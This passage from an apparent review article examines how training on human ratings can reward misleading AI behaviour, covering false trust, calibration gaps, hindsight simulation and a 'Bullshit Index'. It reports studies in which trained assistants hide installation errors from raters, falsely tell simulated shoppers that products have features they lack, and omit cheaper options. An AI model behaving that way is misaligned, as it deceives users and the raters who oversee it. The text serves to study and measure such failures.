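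Chandna and colleagues ran the new model and prompts with the original restrictions put back, to separate the effect of the missing text from that of the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the story was missing again. This is hard to reconcile with the critique's summary, which attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information. The newer model or the new prompts must have helped to stop the reward hacking, but they didn't test these separately.

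They also didn't repeat the human study. Accuracy and reward can't show whether people would find the repaired model's remaining errors more or less convincing than before. A model could become much more accurate even as its remaining mistakes became harder to spot.

They also did not retrain models under the task-specific reward or on the programming task. They expect the task-specific result to have the same problem, since that reward model learned from examples without the passage. In programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators struggled to read. These flaws are less serious than those in the reading task, because most descriptions were intact and the reward came from running the program.

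The original team replied that it had limited the information deliberately to simulate flawed supervision, since people with little time can't check a long article either. It added that popular training software often truncates text and that many companies can't afford to train on long inputs. It also said it had never prompted a model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded one for doing so.

The reply's point about intentions is reasonable, but its case for realism is less convincing. A hurried reader can still look up a quotation, as the evaluators in the human study could, while the reward model had no text to check it against. People's lack of time also doesn't explain why the language model itself saw only a tenth of the passage. Although the paper presented its training as standard practice, a developer who found these restrictions in a real system would probably treat them as bugs.

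The control run doesn't settle the dispute. It replaced the reward model, which had no access to the story, with training on correctness, so both sides would expect a smaller rise in false positives.

### The measures and the size of the effect

The measures remain valid despite the critique. The evaluators had the full passage, the questions had known answers, and people approved more of the trained models' mistakes. Even if the training was unrealistic, the measures correctly detected its effects. Any developer can apply them to another model, given questions with reliable answers and people willing to judge the model's answers under realistic time limits.

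The size of the effect is uncertain. The increase of 24 percentage points in the false positive rate came from a setting where the model could rarely find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so it is a poor estimate of what RLHF does when both have the information they need. The 18-point figure for programming is more credible, but nobody has repeated the experiment with the truncation removed.

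Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and note that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback. They question only how much this experiment shows about training on annotators' ratings.

A more recent experiment found the same kind of divergence without withholding information from the judge, though the judge was an AI. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model, which could see each question and written solution in full, judged whether the answer was right. The judge's approval kept rising, but accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth, fell steadily. So a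 judge that has all the relevant text can still be misled if it is weaker than the model it judges, but this experiment doesn't show how often people would be.

### False trust is a different measure

The false positive rate starts from wrong answers and asks how many people accept. A user deciding whether to rely on an answer needs the reverse: among the answers people accept, how many are wrong? Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, call this false trust. In the notation used earlier,

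false trust = F / approval

The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends heavily on how accurate the model is. Suppose people accept 75% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 44% of the answers they accept are wrong. If it is right 90% of the time, only about 8% are, even though people are no better at spotting its mistakes.

Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Five groups of 25 saw different explanations. The false positive rates below follow from the study's accuracy and acceptance figures, and all values are percentages.

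| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (false positive rate) | Accepted answers that were wrong (false trust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9 | 53 | 47.3 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 64.6 | 52 | 43.6 |
| Full reasoning | 76.0 | 55 | 41.9 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0 | 58 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 47 | 40.9 |

People accepted more wrong answers when they saw an argument for the answer than when they saw no explanation, but false trust fell because they also accepted many more right answers. Such an argument therefore looks harmful if we count the wrong answers people accepted, but not if we measure false trust. The paper says in its introduction that one-sided arguments and full reasoning increased false trust compared with no explanation, but in its own figures both reduced it. The figures do support another of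 the paper's claims, that these explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

Explanations that gave arguments for and against did best on both measures, but each false positive rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance. The study compares explanations, so it can't show how training on ratings affects a model.

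### The calibration gap

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how sure someone is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that each answer was right, then compared those estimates with the answers' correctness and the model's own confidence.

For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen option. For short-answer trivia questions, the team asked the model whether its proposed answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw only the question, the answer and an explanation written by the model.

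The team measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose people give 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 60% of those are right. They give another 40 answers a 50% chance, and 45% of those are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20. The calibration gap is the ECE of people's confidence minus the ECE of the model's confidence.

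A second measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's AUC and people's. The study reports both measures because someone who gives every answer a 70% chance of being right, when 70% of them are, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

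In the main experiments, 301 participants in the United States each judged 40 answers. The table includes results for explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, described below.

| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM 2, multiple choice | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, people with ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration gap | 0.160 | 0.137 | 0.024 |
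| ECE, people with matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, people with ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, people with matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people were mostly overconfident. On trivia, the calibration gap was small, but the discrimination gap was as large as it was for the other models.

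The choice of questions probably exaggerates the overconfidence on trivia. The team picked roughly equal numbers of questions from each level of model confidence, which over-represented difficult ones. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of the selected trivia questions correctly, but 85% of the larger set they came from. Someone whose trust matched the model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident in the experiment.

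A calibration gap can also shrink because the model gets worse. The gap is the difference between two errors, so it would be close to zero if the model became as badly calibrated as its users. *The Alignment Paradox* found that post-training can push a model in that direction. A developer should therefore report people's ECE and the model's ECE as well as the difference.

### Longer explanations and stated doubt

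In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied how certain the explanation sounded and how long it was. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were most confident after long explanations, less confident after short ones, and least confident after the third version.

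The extra text didn't help participants judge correctness. Average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference. Voters on Arena also prefer longer answers, which is a concern if, as this experiment suggests, length can raise trust without making errors easier to detect.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may contribute to the problem, because people prefer detailed explanations and models learn to produce them. They also suggest that a model may commit to an answer and then write text that fits it. They didn't test either explanation. A test would require measuring people's confidence in the same model's answers before and after preference training, as Wen and colleagues did for approval.

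Participants were least confident when the explanation said the model was not sure and most confident when it said the model was sure. To estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence, the researchers divided that confidence into low, medium and high and kept only the judgements in which a participant had happened to see the matching wording. Participants' ECE fell and their AUC rose for all three models.

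This was a simulation, and the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same data they used to measure the improvements, so the improvements in the table are somewhat optimistic. For GPT-3.5, ECE averaged 0.203 and AUC averaged 0.649 across all the thresholds they tried, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

Judging the model's answers more accurately didn't help participants give better answers themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps users only if they can check it or find a better one.

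Labels on a chatbot's answers may have less effect than wording within them. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with different labels indicating confidence or sources, or with no label. They asked how accurate the answers seemed but didn't calculate a calibration gap. The labels slightly changed people's impressions, but this effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever label they saw.

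Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest that people can disagree about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One user assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

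## Comparing ratings with later outcomes

Researchers can check people's judgments of trivia answers against an answer key, but advice usually doesn't have one. Someone who asks a chatbot which laptop to buy usually rates the answer straight away, but finds out whether the advice was good only after buying one. Advice can also be bad even if every sentence in it is true, for example if it describes a laptop accurately but omits that it can't run the software the user needs. Researchers therefore have to compare the rating of the advice with what happened after the user acted on it.

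### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a related problem, in which the model has finished its work but the rater can't see all of it. This is common when a model searches the web or runs commands in the background.

In their theory, the rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever attempt seems more valuable. Let G be the true value of an attempt and G_obs the value the rater expects from what they can see. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with G_obs as the reward, RLHF learns G_obs and trains the model to look good. The rater can be wrong in two directions:

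overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained model with the best possible one. In deceptive inflation, the trained model looks better than the best model and has a higher average overestimation error. In overjustification, the trained model has a lower average underestimation error but performs worse, because it spends effort on impressing the rater.

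They prove that if the model that looks best is not the one that is best, it must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. The amount by which an attempt looks better than it is equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. On average, this amount must be larger for the model that looks best than for the truly best model, because the model that looks best has a higher apparent value but a lower true value. Its overestimation error must therefore be higher, its underestimation error lower, or both.

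In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the user reads. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 2, skipping the installation 0, a visible failure −1, and a hidden failure −2, because the user wastes time discovering it. When the log contains no message, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the job, so the rater's expected value for an empty log is −0.2.

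| | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.2 |
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 0.9 |

RLHF would train this assistant to hide errors, even though showing them is more valuable. With these numbers, the incentive to hide errors would disappear if the rater were suspicious enough to think an empty log probably meant a hidden failure.

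But raters' suspicion can cause overjustification. In the paper's second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If raters take the lack of a message to mean that the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to produce a long log that the user would prefer not to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

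They also simulated both examples, and the trained agents almost always switched behaviour where the theory predicted. When the learning algorithm took into account what the rater could see and would infer, it found the best behaviour in three of four test cases, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the rater's choices didn't contain enough information to identify the best behaviour. The correction also requires knowing what raters believe about what they can't see, and developers rarely know this.

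### A shopping assistant with private information

When people rate advice, they don't yet know how following it will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied this using a simulated shop. Each customer chooses between three versions of a product, such as a television, and must have one particular feature. The assistant can see a list of eight features for each version, but the customer has to ask about them. Sometimes the list leaves a feature unspecified.

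Llama-3.1-70B played the customers. It talked to assistants from two shops, decided what to buy and chose which service it preferred. The researchers used 10,000 such choices to train each assistant, which was built on either Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B. In the standard version, the customer chose its preferred service before learning whether the purchase was suitable.

Liang and colleagues measured the result for the customer with a utility score:

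- No purchase: 0
- A product that fails the requirement: −1
- A suitable product: the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid

In one example, three televisions cost $1,021, $1,486 and $1,816. All had 4K screens, but the customer needed 8K. The assistant trained on immediate ratings said that the two cheaper sets had 8K screens, and the customer bought the cheapest, which gave a utility of −1.

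To compare satisfaction with utility, the researchers rescaled ratings from the 1 to 5 range to the −1 to 1 range, using (rating − 3) / 2. If the customer gives a 5, satisfaction is +1 and utility is −1, the largest possible gap. The rating form reserved a 5 for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information", but the customer could not yet check the accuracy.

A second assistant, trained with the method described below, responded that none of the three televisions had an 8K screen. The customer bought nothing, so the utility was 0. In another example, two televisions had 8K screens, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one gives a utility of 1, and buying the more expensive one gives 1,438 / 1,860 ≈ 0.77.

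As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose steadily and utility fell sharply. The table shows the final scores for Llama-2-7B. The full-hindsight figures come from the first version of *RLHS* (2025).

| What the customer knew when judging | Satisfaction, PPO | Utility, PPO | Satisfaction, DPO | Utility, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation (immediate) | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
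| Whether the purchase was suitable (partial hindsight) | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Full information about the outcome (full hindsight) | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

An unsuitable purchase scores −1, and no other outcome scores below zero. An average utility of −0.71 therefore means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. The average satisfaction across all customers was 0.97, which corresponds to 4.94 out of 5. A developer who chose between these assistants by satisfaction would pick the one that served customers worst.

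Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, using Llama-3-8B. Training on immediate ratings again increased satisfaction and reduced utility.

### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues explain the result by separating two ways to estimate how well things will turn out for the user. Utility in their general theory is a sum over the period after the conversation:

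U = Σ γᵗ · rₜ

Here rₜ is how good step t is for the user, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Foresight value is the average utility the user expects, given their beliefs after the conversation. Hindsight value is the average utility predicted by a separate model of the world that isn't given the conversation.

Buying the $1,021 television is worth 1 to the customer if it has an 8K screen and −1 if it doesn't. If the customer is 50% sure that it does, the foresight value of buying it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If the assistant's claim makes them 90% sure, the foresight value rises to 0.8. The hindsight value is −1 in both cases, because the television doesn't have an 8K screen and the assistant's claim doesn't change that.

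An immediate rating depends on how good the customer expects the purchase to be (its foresight value), so the assistant can improve the rating by giving better advice or by making the customer more optimistic. If the customer rates the assistant after seeing the outcome, optimism improves the rating only if it led to a better purchase.

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation addresses this problem. After the customer talks to the assistant and makes a decision, a model simulates the outcome, and the rater sees it before judging the conversation. The rest of the training is ordinary PPO or DPO. Because the outcome is simulated, nobody has to buy an unsuitable television or follow dangerous advice to produce the training data.

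How much of the future a rater needs to see depends on the decision. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see N steps after the conversation, the estimated difference in utility between two assistants is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

where R is the difference between the best and worst possible reward in one step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. One step is enough to see whether a television has an 8K screen, but the effects of a career change may take years to appear.

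Partial hindsight also gives the rater only a partial view, which is the problem Lang and colleagues analysed. In one failure case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950. The assistant trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. The utility was 770 / 950 ≈ 0.81, but the customer would learn only that the racks were adjustable, so they would have no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still reward assistants for concealing prices.

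### Testing the trained assistants on people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States and gave them the same kind of shopping task, with imaginary purchases. Half used a Llama-3-8B assistant trained with DPO on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

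| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer could not have used them to tell which assistant gave better advice. The second ratings differed clearly between the two. People's first ratings also correlated with their utility for the hindsight-trained assistant, but not significantly for the other.

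In the simulation, customers were far more satisfied with the Llama-2 assistants trained on immediate ratings, but in the human study, people rated the two Llama-3 assistants about equally. The human study shows that immediate ratings did not reflect a large difference in outcomes. It can't show that training increased people's satisfaction, because it had no untrained assistant for comparison.

The result is less certain than 200 participants might suggest. The study used 10 shopping scenarios and gave participants replies the assistants had generated in advance, so each assistant was tested on 10 sets of replies. The published significance test for utility (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸) matches a calculation that treats the 100 participants per assistant as independent. That calculation exaggerates the strength of the evidence if people in the same scenario tended to have the same outcome.

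### Transfer to truthfulness tests

Liang and colleagues also tested whether training on shopping changed how the models handled other subjects. On a two-option version of TruthfulQA, models trained with partial hindsight did better than the original models, while those trained on immediate ratings did worse. The table shows two further tests of Llama-3-8B. HaluEval tests whether a model can detect invented information in an answer, reply or summary. The privacy test score is the correlation between the model's judgements about acceptable uses of personal data and people's.

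| | Original | After immediate ratings | After partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, answers to questions | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Privacy judgements | 0.615 | 0.603 | 0.664 |

The researchers take this as evidence that truthfulness learned in the shop carried over to other tasks. The gains on HaluEval are small, at 1 to 4 percentage points over the original model. The clearest changes are 7-point drops on answers and summaries after training on immediate ratings. HaluEval tests whether a model can spot made-up claims in someone else's text. A model could get worse at this without becoming more willing to mislead a customer, so the drops may partly reflect a general loss of ability from training on a narrow task.

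### Simulated customers and simulated outcomes

Language models supplied all the ratings used in training. To check that the models behaved like people, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of 10 scenarios. Llama-3.1-70B preferred the same shop as the majority in all 10, and its actions, such as what to buy, matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to rule out frequent disagreement, since a model that agreed with the majority 75% of the time would still match it in all 10 about 6% of the time. Majority votes also hide differences between individuals, which matters if some customers are much easier to mislead than others.

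The shop's design rewarded misleading advice unusually well because customers couldn't see the features, read reviews or look up the product elsewhere. A false claim nearly always went unchallenged until after the purchase, whereas many real shoppers can check a specification in seconds. The experiment is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward bad advice when users depend on the adviser for information, but it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary chatbots.

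How well the remedy works also depends on the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps because its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so training doesn't reward the assistant for distorting the user's expectations. They tested this by replacing the much larger simulator with Llama-2-7B, which simulated outcomes for its own training. With PPO, utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings.

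A simulator that has the product details can easily predict whether a television meets a stated requirement, but predicting the result of a medical treatment or a divorce is much harder. If the simulator consistently overrated one treatment, the assistant would learn to recommend it, even if it never had to exaggerate. Removing the incentive to mislead users therefore isn't enough to make the advice good.

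### Following real users

Studies that follow real users don't rely on a simulator, although they introduce other problems. The most informative is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a randomised trial by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute. They recruited 2,302 people in the UK for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a personal issue involving health, work or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Participants rated the conversation immediately afterwards, and about 95% returned two to three weeks later to report whether they had followed the advice and how they were doing.

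Of those who discussed a personal issue, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. Their initial ratings of how safe, concrete or valuable the advice was did not predict whether they followed it, after controlling for their stated intentions and how surprising they found the advice. The model's overall sycophancy didn't predict this either, but in an exploratory analysis, people whom the model flattered more were more likely to follow its advice.

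At the follow-up, participants rated whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it gave scores about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The difference was the same among people who had talked about hobbies and followed a suggestion about those. By then, the personal-advice and hobby groups were indistinguishable on a combined measure of well-being from several questionnaires (a difference of −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04), although the delayed rating alone would suggest that GPT-4o's personal advice had worked.

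Delaying ratings lets users correct false expectations, as when a customer finds that a television isn't 8K, but it doesn't establish what the advice caused. Someone who feels better two weeks after a conversation can't know how they would have felt without it, and may credit the advice for an improvement that would have happened anyway. Measuring the effect of the advice requires a comparison group.

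Results also depend on the comparison group. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot improved people's momentary well-being more than journaling did, especially when the topic was negative. Luettgau and colleagues found that people who had discussed personal problems felt slightly worse immediately after the conversation than those who had discussed hobbies. Neither comparison shows whether people would be better off weeks later than if they had done nothing. The UK trial had no group that didn't use a chatbot, and it filtered out potentially harmful replies, so it provides little evidence about systems with weaker safeguards.

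*Bloom* (2025) compared people using an exercise app with an AI coach to people using a version without one. Participants' satisfaction with their activity level rose by 1.41 points in the coached group and 1.02 in the other. Reported physical activity rose by almost the same amount in both groups, by 334 and 346 MET-minutes (minutes of exercise weighted by intensity) respectively. The coach may have improved how people felt about their exercise without getting them to do more than the other group. However, the results varied a lot between individuals, and the activity figures come from a questionnaire.

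Ratings can also fall when results improve. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used logged conversations to estimate what would happen if a health coach always used external tools instead of never using them. In two of four groups of users, the estimated score for objective results rose while satisfaction fell. Both rose in the third group and fell in the fourth. A developer training on satisfaction alone would have discouraged tool use in the first two groups, even though it seemed to improve their results. A trial would have to confirm these estimates.

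Regret is another delayed measure, and it applies to decisions that can't be undone by returning a product. *Would I regret being different?* (2025), a study of imagined workplace decisions about using AI, measured it with the Decision Regret Scale, an established five-item questionnaire. But regret depends on more than the outcome. In *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), people who received guidance during a data analysis task felt more regret about relying on it when it was attributed to an AI than when it was attributed to an expert or a group of analysts. They felt less regret when the guidance had increased their confidence. A persuasive assistant might therefore reduce regret without improving the decision, particularly if the user never finds out what a better choice would have been. The Claude users who gave a thumbs-up after apparently adopting a false belief were in a similar position.

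Longer studies can detect slower effects, but they lose participants. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) acknowledges that its 28-day trial may have been too short to detect changes in emotional well-being and relied mainly on participants' own reports.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a site for talking to AI characters, for about a year. It found that sustained use for companionship predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Yet continued use is often treated as a sign of satisfaction, as in the A/B tests that favoured an overly agreeable ChatGPT because people kept coming back. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey, though, and the statistical correction for dropouts rests on assumptions about why they left. The researchers also didn't assign people to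 use a companion, so people whose lives were getting worse may have been more likely to keep talking to one.

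## Comparing what a model says with what it believes

The shop assistant that described a 4K television as 8K may have misread its product list, or read it correctly and made the claim anyway. The customer ends up with the wrong television in both cases, and neither the rating nor the utility score shows which happened.

The way to fix an assistant's false claims depends on their cause. A model that lacks information needs better data, a search tool, or training to express uncertainty. These don't help much when the model has the right information but its claims don't depend on it. In that case, developers have to change what training rewards.

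*The Polite Liar* (2025) applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshitting. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter cares only about the effect on the audience, not the truth. Neither has to say anything false. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors for language models, counts even a true statement as a lie if the model believed it was false. An honest speaker can also be wrong, for example because they have a faulty picture of the world (*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026).

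Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed. In these studies, a model's "belief" is the answer it gives to a direct, neutral question, or the probability it assigns to that answer.

### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up to the shopping study, propose a measure of how little a model's claims depend on its beliefs. Each statement has a belief p, the probability the model gives to its being true, and a claim y, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Then

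Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ · √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model asserts, μ₀ is the average belief in those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it asserts. The formula for r gives the ordinary correlation when one of the two variables is a yes or no. An index near 0 means claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means the two are almost unrelated.

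Suppose two sellers hold the same beliefs about a television.

| Statement | Belief | Sincere seller | Indifferent seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has Wi-Fi | 0.9 | Asserts | Denies |
| It has HDR | 0.8 | Asserts | Asserts |
| It has a 4K screen | 0.7 | Asserts | Asserts |
| It plays 3D films | 0.3 | Denies | Denies |
| It has an OLED panel | 0.2 | Denies | Denies |
| It has a large screen | 0.1 | Denies | Asserts |

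The beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.311, and each seller asserts half of the statements, so √(q(1 − q)) is 0.5. For the sincere seller, the average belief is 0.8 for asserted statements and 0.2 for denied ones:

r = (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.311 × 0.5 ≈ 0.96, so the index is 0.04

For the indifferent seller, the averages are 0.533 and 0.467:

r = (0.533 − 0.467) / 0.311 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11, so the index is 0.89

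The sincere seller doesn't score exactly zero because beliefs come in degrees and these claims don't.

### What training on satisfaction did to claims

Liang and colleagues tested the assistants they had already trained on immediate ratings in the simulated shop. In each of 1,200 scenarios, they varied the information the assistant was given about the cheapest of the three products. The assistant's list showed that the product had the feature the customer needed, showed that it didn't, or omitted the feature. A customer would be happiest to hear that the cheapest product was suitable, so a false claim about that product could raise the rating most. A strong language model then classified the assistant's claim.

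The table shows percentages of answers before and after training.

| What the list said | Llama-3-8B claimed the product had the feature | Llama-3-8B was uncertain | Llama-2-7B claimed the product had the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 76.5 → 94.5 |
| Nothing (unknown) | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 22.3 → 79.1 |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 18.8 → 70.9 |

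With the three conditions weighted equally, the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that matched the list fell from 71% before training to 44% after. The assistant had the same lists before training and usually described an unknown feature as uncertain, so missing information can't explain the drop.

The paper calls both kinds of false claim deception, but claiming a feature that the list left out is close to Frankfurt's idea of bullshit. The assistant had no information to contradict, and some of its claims might have been true by luck. Claiming a feature that the list showed the product lacked looks more like a lie.

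To measure how far claims depended on the list, the researchers used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association between two sets of categories) to 1 (a perfect one). For a table with three rows and three columns,

V = √(χ² / 2n)

where n is the number of answers and χ² grows as the table departs from what one would expect if claims had nothing to do with the list. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269 for Llama-3-8B. The same calculation on the Llama-2-7B figures gives a fall from about 0.43 to 0.21. The trained assistants were therefore not wholly indifferent to the facts, since they still claimed a feature more often when the product had it.

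The Bullshit Index rose from 0.379 to 0.665, meaning the correlation between belief and claim weakened from about 0.62 to 0.34. Meanwhile, the share of answers rated 5 out of 5 for satisfaction rose to more than 80%. The paper describes this as a 48% increase, apparently meaning percentage points.

The untrained assistant's claims followed its product list fairly closely and the trained one's didn't. A customer would notice that difference, even if there was little honesty to lose, as some philosophers would say. In the abstract quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks and colleagues argue that language models are always, in an important way, indifferent to the truth of what they produce. That may be right about a model's motives, if it has any.

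Liang and colleagues conclude that training did not change the model's beliefs but made it less committed to reporting them. Their evidence is that the trained assistants often asserted features to which they gave a low probability. This shows that the assistants' claims differed from their beliefs, but the researchers give no separate figures for how accurate the beliefs were before and after training, so the beliefs may have become less accurate too.

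### Problems with the index

The index can't be calculated for a model that asserts everything, because there are no denied statements to average. Asserting everything is the most extreme form of the behaviour the index is meant to detect. The index is also unstable when denials are rare. With the beliefs in the example, the index is 0.42 if the seller denies only the large screen and 0.71 if it denies only the 3D films.

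The index can also rise when claims still follow beliefs. The seller who denies only the large screen considers everything it asserts more likely than the one thing it denies. It just needs less confidence to make a claim. An AUC calculated from its beliefs and claims would be 1, yet its index is ten times the sincere seller's. Some of the rise from 0.379 to 0.665 could likewise come from saying yes more readily, which is still bad for customers but isn't the same as ignoring the facts.

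A model that consistently lies, denying what it believes and asserting what it doesn't, gets the same 0.04 as the sincere seller because the index ignores the sign of the correlation. Liang and colleagues intended this, since a liar does keep track of the truth, and they recommend checking the sign separately. Reporting only the index could present a liar as a model with little bullshit.

The index also depends on which statements are tested. On BullshitEval, the team's set of 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of AI assistant, the calculation used only scenarios in which the prompt told the model about a drawback, such as a fund's high risk. If a model believes nearly all of these statements, its beliefs hardly vary and can't correlate reliably with what it discloses. The scores of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o therefore may not show the almost complete indifference to truth that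 they suggest. The same table gives correlations of −0.48 and −0.13, which don't match the index values and are probably ten times too large.

Finally, the index depends on how researchers measure the model's belief. Liang and colleagues asked the model whether the product had the feature, allowed only yes or no, and used the probability of the first token of its reply. Even a model with no information about the feature must divide its probability between the two answers. Training that makes a model say yes to customers may also make it answer yes to this question. The measured belief would then rise with the claim, and the index would miss the change. The researchers acknowledge that these probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

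The table of claims avoids most of these problems. The researchers wrote the product lists, so they knew what information the assistant had and didn't need to ask it. The false claims and the fall in Cramér's V are therefore better evidence than the index.

### Four kinds of misleading language

An assistant can mislead a customer without making a false claim. Liang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini look for four kinds of misleading language and estimated how each related to evaluators' utility when they bought something. The effects below are on the shopping study's scale from −1 to 1, with the other three kinds held constant.

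| | What it means | Rise in the shop after training (points) | Effect on utility, before → after | Agreement between people (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Persuasive language with no substance | 39.8 | +0.11 → +0.08 | 0.18 |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | 26.8 | −0.15 → +0.04 | 0.03 |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving something out | 57.8 | −0.49 → −0.89 | 0.11 |
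| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6 | −0.58 → −0.53 | 0.18 |

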